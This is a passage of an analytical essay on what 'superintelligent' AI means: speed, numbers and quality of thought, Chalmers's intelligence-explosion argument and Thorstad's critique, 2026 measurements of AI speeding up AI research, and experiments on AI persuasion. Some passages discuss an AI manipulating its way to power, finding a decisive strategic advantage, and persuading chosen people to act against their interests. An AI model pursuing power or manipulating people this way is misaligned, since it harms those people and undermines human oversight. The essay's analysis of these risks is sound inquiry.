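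Quality is the form closest to AI++. Bostrom described it as thinking that surpasses ours by at least as much as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's or a dolphin's. Some otherwise normal people can't recognise a simple tune. They lack a specific talent rather than general brainpower, so there may be other talents that every human lacks and such a mind could have. Bostrom also doubted that quantity could always replace quality. An office building full of hack writers, for example, would probably not have produced anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

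Which form of greater capability helps most depends on the task. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Ten people would be as good as one fast thinker at checking a million documents. Neither speed nor numbers would help much if the task required an idea that none of these people would ever have.

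### Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, used speed to argue that something we would all call superintelligent is possible, even if we can't define the word. He imagined a computer that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. If it started with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. General relativity took Einstein another ten years, but would take the simulation less than four more days.

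Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He chose the example because it assumes only that a computer could simulate a brain and then run the simulation faster. He also imagined sped-up versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies working together. He thought they would soon leave ordinary people with little intellectual work except understanding and carrying out their ideas.

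Pinker replied that speed is of limited use in searching for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose we write each theory as a string of $n$ ones and zeros, so there are $2^n$ candidates. A machine that checks candidates a thousand times faster can search strings only about ten digits longer in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If it could previously search all the 40-digit theories, it can now search all the 50-digit ones, but the right theory may be much longer. Pinker argued that what matters is knowing which tiny part of the space to search.

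Aaronson objected that he had already allowed for this, because the simulation has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it gets its extra speed. This is a good answer for the discoveries we know Einstein made, but we still don't know how many more he would have made in a thousand years.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pressed this point in the comments. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, and who was also sped up a thousandfold. That scientist would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Speed was therefore not what made Einstein exceptional, and what IQ tests measure may not have been either, since the mediocre scientist might have had as high an IQ. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced his great papers within days, but thought nobody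 could be confident about what would have followed.

Einstein lived to 76, so his later career gives some evidence of what he would have done with more time. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a post on a physicist's blog, points out that he spent decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress on it. The physicist doubts that age explains this, and thinks older scientists are not much worse at thinking than younger ones unless they have dementia. On this view, Einstein's background, temperament and interests suited certain problems. Once he had solved them, the same interests led him towards a theory that was never going to work, and another thousand years might have taken him no further.

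The blog New Savanna compares the search for good ideas to diamond mining. A robot that digs a thousand times as fast as a human miner is extremely valuable in the right sort of rock, but it will find no diamonds in the middle of Vermont. Nobody has a map of where good ideas are, so thinkers rely on their own hunches and style. Two equally good prospectors can have very different careers if one starts a hundred miles from the diamonds and the other starts three thousand miles away.

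The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons concludes, however, that Aaronson's argument works again if we simulate a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time. Many physicists working over a century produced the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone would not have produced with another century. Aaronson gave Davis much the same answer, that nothing limits us to speeding up one person.

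The population has to be varied, though. Suppose each scientist has one chance in a thousand of having the right hunch about a problem. If a thousand scientists have independent hunches, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A thousand copies of one scientist, all with the same hunch, still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success between them. Copying an AI is therefore like adding new scientists only if the copies come to think differently.

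Science also has to wait for experiments. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of the time needed for a discovery and experiments take up the rest. If we speed up only the thinking by a factor of $s$, the whole process gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If thinking takes 90% of the time needed to make a discovery, speeding it up a thousandfold would make discoveries about ten times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, they would be only about twice as fast. A very fast scientist could avoid some of the remaining delay by choosing better experiments, or by working on problems where the evidence is already available. A commenter on Aaronson's blog thinks special relativity was one of these problems. By the commenter's dating, physicists had the theory it rests on in 1862, so a fast enough mind could have discovered special relativity 43 years before Einstein did.

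A faster mind has the same thoughts sooner. This can be enormously valuable or worthless, depending on the thoughts, so speed is not a substitute for quality. But a large and varied population of ordinary scientists eventually has ideas that none of them would have had alone, so speed and numbers together can achieve much of what we might have expected only from a higher-quality mind.

Davis also asked why it would matter if we replayed all of human history at a thousand times the speed, since everything would just happen a thousand times as fast. It would matter if only some minds sped up, rather than everyone together.

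### Whether human minds are already universal

If there are thoughts we can't have however fast we think, quality superintelligence differs in kind from speed. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, believes there are no such thoughts. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people.

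Deutsch says that human brains are Turing-complete, meaning that they can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Only speed and memory would then limit what they can run, and we could add as much of both as any AI had, perhaps by using the same technology to extend our brains. He therefore rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond us in the way that quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

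Speed and memory are big limits, however. Someone could in principle run a superintelligence's program with pencil and paper, but a lifetime would be far too short to work through even one of its thoughts. A person who carried out one step of the program every second, without sleeping, would complete about 2.2 billion steps in 70 years, and a laptop can do that many in about a second.

Even if the clerk lived long enough, it is doubtful that he would understand anything, because a person can follow every instruction in a long calculation without being able to explain what it is about. But Deutsch points out that people have used pencil and paper for centuries to understand things they couldn't work out in their heads. One reply in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* is that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together.

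Deutsch gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. He accepts that we could not solve many such problems within the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about $4 \times 10^{30}$ possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. But mathematicians have found methods that rule out most routes without checking them, and have used these methods to find the shortest route through tens of thousands of points. No realistic increase in speed would have achieved this without the better methods. A mind that regularly found such methods for problems we could see how to solve only by checking every possibility would look like a quality superintelligence, even if we could in principle have done everything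 it did.

Another of Deutsch's claims makes Turing completeness less reassuring. He guesses that we could give an ape a human mind by rewiring its neurons, without adding anything to its brain. If so, an ape's brain can already run a human mind, yet no ape can do algebra. The difference is in what Deutsch calls software. By the same reasoning, better software could put an AI as far above us as we are above apes, even if our brains could run that software too.

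Deutsch thinks this won't happen, because people already have the program that matters, one that can create explanations. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from Turing completeness. Patel asked whether everyone has this program, given that over a fifth of American adults in one survey couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that nearly all of them could learn quantum computing if they absorbed enough of the relevant culture and wanted to. If he is right, some people who are universal still can't total a bank deposit slip, so universality is compatible with very large differences in what people can do in practice.

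Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This removes any guarantee that we can understand everything, but it doesn't show that our understanding has a limit. Physicists understand a fair amount about black holes despite not having evolved to do so.

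The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more modest version of the universality argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They observe that once a system passes the threshold of universality, its total resources limit it more than the complexity of any one part. They think humans passed a similar threshold when they developed language. In their view, the important difference between Archimedes and Newton was that Newton lived later and had more to build on, not that he was smarter. They note that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but students with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks now learn it at university.

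We might therefore be able to learn much of what a superintelligence discovered, if it chose to teach us, but we would still depend on it to make the discoveries. Some of its decisions might also have no short explanation. For example, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every reply the opponent could make over the following moves, and the full list could be too long for anyone to read.

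### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Hanania argues that returns to intelligence diminish quickly for most tasks, because the tasks are either so easy that extra intelligence is wasted or so hard that it hardly helps. Once you understand that five times five is twenty-five, being cleverer doesn't help you understand it better. Someone with an IQ of 120 would probably give more sensible advice than someone with an IQ of 80 on how America could bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He thinks the same of predicting the size of the world economy in 2250.

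He suggests that we overrate intelligence because we pay so much attention to the few tasks that some people can do and others can't, such as getting a degree or making a discovery in physics. He thinks there are probably far more tasks that either everyone or nobody can do.

Some of the tasks that nobody can do, however, are impossible for any mind, while others are just too hard for us, as algebra is for chimpanzees. People have mistaken one kind for the other. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from the colours missing from its light. Other old ambitions, such as building a perpetual motion machine, really were impossible, and we have good physical reasons to think so. We have no such reasons to think that governing a country far better than anyone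 has managed is possible or impossible.

Hanania's case is stronger for politics than for science. Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing enormous numbers of practice games, which worked because the practice games were identical to real ones. To practise taking over a country, a machine would need a model of the country. It could only check the model's accuracy by testing it against reality, which would require control the machine doesn't yet have.

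He adds that societies get complicated faster than they get bigger. A group of $n$ people contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so a party of three has three relationships and a party of six has fifteen. A town of 10,000 has about 50 million. From this and the poor record of epidemic forecasts, he concludes that we have practically no ability to model complex phenomena.

Having many interacting parts does not alone make a society impossible to predict. The atmosphere has far more of them, but forecasters can usually predict whether it will rain tomorrow because they don't have to track each part. A mind could also learn about society without a complete model by trying something small and watching what happens, as politicians and advertisers do. Learning this way would be slower than practising chess, and other people would notice some of the failures. But an AI that talked to millions of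 people a day would get much more of this practice than any politician.

A far more capable mind might also not need to predict people very well. One of Hanania's readers objects that Hanania imagines an AI manipulating its way to power, when it could instead invent technology that works regardless of what people think. The steam engine transformed societies that its inventors could never have modelled. A small advantage in understanding can also have large effects in engineering, because a device works the same way each time and people can copy it, whereas a speech that succeeds in one country may fail in the next.

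### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman make the argument about prediction more precise. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they distinguish work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategy for a company or a country, which takes years to judge. They expect AI to have a much smaller advantage at strategy, because events far enough in the future are unpredictable to everyone.

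Weather shows why. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at size $\epsilon$ and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size $\Delta$. The forecast is then useful for

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

days. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. As with Pinker's search through theories, multiplying our abilities merely adds a fixed amount to what we can do. (The real atmosphere is even less forgiving, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.)

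A person who relied on averages would predict rain on a given day next year about as well as the best possible forecaster. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of long-term plans, so a strategy with many branches would have little advantage over a simple one.

They support this with data on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. They argue that if handling information were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top one in a thousand, about three standard deviations above average, but the leaders in the data do not.

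| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayor | 0.6 | 679 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Among chief executives, though, those who run larger companies score higher on average and earn more. This could be because intelligence helps people run companies, or because it helps them get the job. Either way, it is some evidence against the view that intelligence matters little to leaders. Medical schools also select students largely by exam results, while company boards also look for experience, contacts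 and confidence, so we would expect doctors to score higher even if both jobs rewarded intelligence equally.

The data also cover only differences between humans. If people are all fairly poor at planning ten years ahead, and some are only slightly better than others, luck will affect their results more than skill does. A mind far outside the human range might still plan much better. Barak and Edelman grant that they can't rule this out, but they see no evidence for it.

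Their essay compares two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and one run entirely by AI. They think this is fairer than comparing AI with unaided people, since people will use AI too. They expect the company run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage. A reader objected that even if most long-term strategies fail, an AI would need to find only one that gives it a decisive advantage.

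Unpredictability also matters less when the planner can change the plan along the way. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind during a crossing but can keep adjusting the sails. An AI that couldn't see further ahead than a human chief executive might still respond to each surprise within seconds, in a thousand places at once. That could be a large advantage even where better forecasting would help little.

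### Three curves

The three simple patterns below, each with a real task, show different ways that success can depend on intelligence. Each step to the right represents an equal improvement in the relevant skill.

| Task | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: expected score against the best human | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Software: share of a company's known bugs fixed | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
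| Mathematics: chance of proving one hard theorem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The chess figures follow from the Elo formula, with steps of 200 points, and the others are invented.

In chess, the first step above the best human adds 26 percentage points to the score and the fourth adds only two, because nobody can score more than 100%. The limit is even lower against stronger opponents. Most experts believe that chess, like draughts, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If they are right, a superintelligence could never beat an opponent that made no mistakes, even if that opponent were a simple program that could only play chess.

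On some tasks, success rises **steadily** with skill. A company's list of bugs, for example, contains some that a beginner could fix in a minute and others that defeat its best programmers. If the difficulties are evenly spread, each improvement in skill brings a few more bugs within reach. The gains end once every bug can be fixed.

**Sudden threshold.** A proof with a gap in it is not a proof. The American mathematician Richard Hamilton worked out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but nobody had proved it until Grigori Perelman finished the job in the early 2000s. Anyone who had measured success by counting proofs would have seen no progress for about a century. (Hamilton and Perelman are also a good reason to doubt that scientists only do short-term work.)

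Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we could make the software line bend up or down by spacing the steps differently. The ceiling in chess and the jump in mathematics would remain, because they depend only on the order of the steps. A general claim that each extra unit of intelligence brings less than the last therefore has little meaning, while the claim that a task has a ceiling and people are already close to it has a clear meaning on any scale. How much smarter than us a machine is hardly matters for tasks like that, but it could matter more than anything else for tasks with a threshold somewhere above us.

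### Where AI has pulled far ahead

Chess is still the clearest case of a machine far above the best human. A phone can now play at grandmaster level, and according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best programs have ratings above 3600. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If human and computer ratings are comparable, a gap of 718 points gives the program an expected score of about 0.98 per game, so Carlsen at his best could hope for a few draws in a hundred games.

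The history of chess also counts against the hope that people with AI tools will keep up with AI alone. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program regularly beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. A company is very different from a chess game, but in chess people eventually stopped improving on the machine's decisions.

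The margin in arithmetic is even larger. Like chess, arithmetic has fixed rules and answers that a machine can check for itself.

Software engineering is less clear-cut. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview means the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days. A good engineer given two days would expect to finish most of them. Kokotajlo also forecast that AI companies would need their human engineers more than their AI ones until about mid-2028. By the spring of 2026, AI was therefore not far better than the best engineers across the whole job, although it wrote code much faster.

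We also lack comparable evidence about running a company or a country. A ten-year strategy takes ten years to judge, and AI agents capable of attempting one have existed for much less time.

The usual tests would probably not reveal that a machine was far more capable than people. METR's tasks have to be ones that a person can do, so completing all of them would show only that a machine was at least as good as the people who set the standard. To find out whether it was far above us at science, we would need problems that nobody has solved and some way of checking the answers. We would also have to keep finding new problems, because solving one would not show how much harder a problem the machine could solve.

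## Whether slightly smarter machines lead to vastly smarter ones

We should expect very different things from a machine slightly smarter than the best human and a machine far smarter than us. But if the first would soon build the second, evidence that the first was coming would also be evidence that the second was. I. J. Good thought this would happen, because a smarter machine would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers set out the argument in separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

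### From AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++

The extension premise is that AI as intelligent as an average person will soon lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than anyone. The amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Soon" means within decades. Both premises make an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, which stop systems from using their ability to build other systems. A war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build such systems could do this.

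Chalmers supports the extension premise by pointing out that once people have a method for making something, they can usually improve the method. Ordinary reproduction is an exception, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. So is copying a human brain, because even a perfect copy is no cleverer than the original. But AI developers can improve a learning algorithm or train a program for longer, which is how they have made each recent model better than the last. The extension premise therefore looks better supported now than it did in 2010.

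The amplification premise needs more argument. Call the first AI+ $\text{AI}_1$ and its creator $\text{AI}_0$, and let $\delta$ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an $\text{AI}_1$.
2. Every $\text{AI}_n$ will create an $\text{AI}_{n+1}$ that is more intelligent than itself by at least $\delta$.
3. If this series goes on without end, it eventually contains AI++.

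The first step is true by definition. The second, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers must be able to design a system about 10% more intelligent than the best they could design.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parallel argument that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. Suppose we train a "superteacher", who is better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the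 human brain would eventually hinder further improvement. An AI designer, unlike a teacher, can redesign the pupil's brain. But since the two arguments have the same form, we need an independent reason to believe the proportionality thesis about AI.

### What repeated improvements add up to

Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and that AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the multiple that Chalmers suggests. The number of generations needed is

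$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3,$$

so the 49th generation passes the target.

Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21.$$

However long the series continues, the total never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. As a rough check, $1 + x$ is never more than $e^x$, so the total can't exceed $e^{0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots} = e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22 times the starting level.

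Two other patterns help to show how much depends on the size of later gains.

| Gains in successive generations | Level after 10 generations (start = 1) | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, ... (each gain a tenth larger) | 4.4 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | About $6 \times 10^{19}$ |
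| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... (each gain half the last) | 1.21 | Never |

The last two rows start with the same two gains and are still fairly close after ten generations. Yet the series in the third row does eventually reach a hundredfold, although at one generation per second this would take nearly two trillion years.

An endless series of improvements therefore need not reach AI++. If the halving series began with a machine as intelligent as the cleverest human, every later machine would be AI+ and smarter than the one that built it, but none would be far smarter than that human.

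The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection to Chalmers. Chalmers replied that the definition of $\delta$ already excludes shrinking gains, because every gain has to be at least $\delta$. This is correct, but it moves the disagreement to the second step of the argument, which says that machines will keep making gains of that size. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. He also pointed out that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of system. If each gain is 10%, it has to hold for about 49 generations of one kind of system.

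### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against expecting the growth that the argument depends on. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach our level of it, but he denies that we have good reason to expect rapid growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude above us. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

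Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the example of Alan Turing. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether returns would stay high after dozens of rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Even if we restate the thesis in terms of design ability, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any, so they could hardly have continued the series of improvements. These objections to the example seem right to me, but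 they don't show that the thesis is false.

One reason Thorstad also gives for expecting gains to shrink is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but this took far more effort because research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

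Bottlenecks and physical limits could also slow progress. A better chip design is of little use until somebody has built the factory, mined the materials and supplied the power. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings.

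The comparison with Elo ratings is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizons now fit that description. But a machine that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, and developers have used exponentially more computing power to achieve that growth.

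Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who wrote the speed of progress as

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. If a machine does its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom also modelled a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

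Bostrom based his claim that recalcitrance falls on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort. In the 2022 working paper of the same name, Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. The history of chips is therefore evidence that recalcitrance rises.

### How defenders can reply

Chalmers's 2012 reply came out before Thorstad's paper but answers some of it. Chalmers doubts that any one method would take us to AI++, but expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, or in Thorstad's terms, to move to another pond. Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, as Chalmers believes, we still wouldn't know how large each step would be or how many steps machines could take.

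If gains in intelligence run out, Chalmers relies on speed and numbers instead. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice. For practical purposes this may be close enough to vastly greater intelligence, but Chalmers would be giving up the claim that each generation thinks better than the last.

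Economists have a more direct answer to the problem that new ideas get harder to find. Progress also depends on how many researchers are looking for them. Chip makers kept up Moore's law for decades, despite falling research productivity, by adding researchers. An AI that can do research adds to the number of researchers, and each improvement to it adds more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automating research can offset diminishing returns in two ways: progress in one area of research raises productivity in others, and higher economic output funds more research.

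Thorstad could accept all of this and still expect growth to slow. Ideas get harder to find, but the supply of researchers also grows, and whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

### Measuring the feedback

Recursive self-improvement refers to AI helping to build better AI, but people disagree about what counts. In a July note, METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for development done entirely by AI. People can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even when they agree on all the facts.

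Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining. It is self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r \times e \times c > 1.$$

- $r$ is how much progress in algorithms a given increase in research effort brings.
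- $e$ is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- $c$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They estimate that $r$ is about 1 and $c$ is about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. So $e$ has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

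To estimate the real figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, this is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

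Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the real return even further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest return may be higher. The calculation also relies on rough estimates throughout. In METR's July note, two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

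### What the laboratories report

By Anthropic's count, Claude was writing about 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, which also includes deciding what code to write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

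In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. A newer, 11-week assessment by METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is close to a doubling. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year.

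These figures are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. The stated reason, that the evidence might help competitors, may well be true, but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate of 80%.

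Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubling of overall progress understates AI's effect on research work. AI speeds up this work but doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, so the work must have become far more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. This seems plausible, but it also means that a very large increase in research work has only doubled progress, as Thorstad would expect if returns diminish.

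METR's finding doesn't settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like an epidemic's. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. Chalmers's series, in which each gain is half the previous one, is like an outbreak with a reproduction number of one half. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

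### Faster research and a larger gap

Faster research produces each generation sooner but doesn't necessarily make it a bigger improvement on the last. Chalmers describes a machine that needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He accepts that the laws of physics would prevent this. In his example, intelligence would not pass a hundred times its starting level until less than a microsecond before the four years were up.

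Suppose research speeds up as before, but each gain in intelligence is half the last. There would still be infinitely many generations in four years, but the total gain would be only about 21%. Even an unlimited increase in the speed of research can therefore produce machines only slightly more intelligent than the first ones.

The gains could also be large but confined to a few abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster. It is much harder to check whether a company's plan is wise. Chalmers had already raised the possibility that large gains would be confined to programming ability, but he suspected that enough other abilities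 would rise with it to make the result interesting.

Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. If AI made that part free, training would cost half as much, and any further savings would have to come from the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others.

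To test the amplification premise, we would have to compare generations of machines instead of years, to see whether each machine designed by AI improved on its designer by at least as much as the previous one did. Nobody can do this yet. CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, so the series Chalmers describes has not begun.

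## What each meaning of "smarter" implies for AI persuasion

The claim that a smarter AI could talk people into anything is easier to check than most claims about smarter machines, because researchers have already set AI against skilled human persuaders. But the experiments measure something more modest than what most people worry about. "Superhuman persuasion" can mean at least three things:

- An AI shifts the average opinion of a group more than human persuaders do.
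- An AI gets some people to do things that cost them a lot.
- An AI can get a chosen person to do anything at all.

A small shift in average opinion could decide a close election, and a fraudster who writes to a million people needs only a few of them to send money. But someone who wants a particular bank manager to open a vault has to persuade that manager.

Averages don't show these differences. Suppose a conversation raises a group's average agreement with a policy from 40 to 53 on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved by 13 points, or about a quarter of the group may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. Either way, we don't learn whether any of them would hand over their savings.

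### Shifting average opinion

Early AI systems were not especially persuasive, but results later improved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that a debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters, and that a 2023 review found AI no more persuasive than people on average. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and others have since found that AI can also persuade people to believe them. In 2025, work on GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues suggested that AI could be at least as persuasive as ordinary people recruited online.

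*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

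The 2025 experiments didn't include human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI was more persuasive than people. For the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human for a text conversation, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, typically for about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

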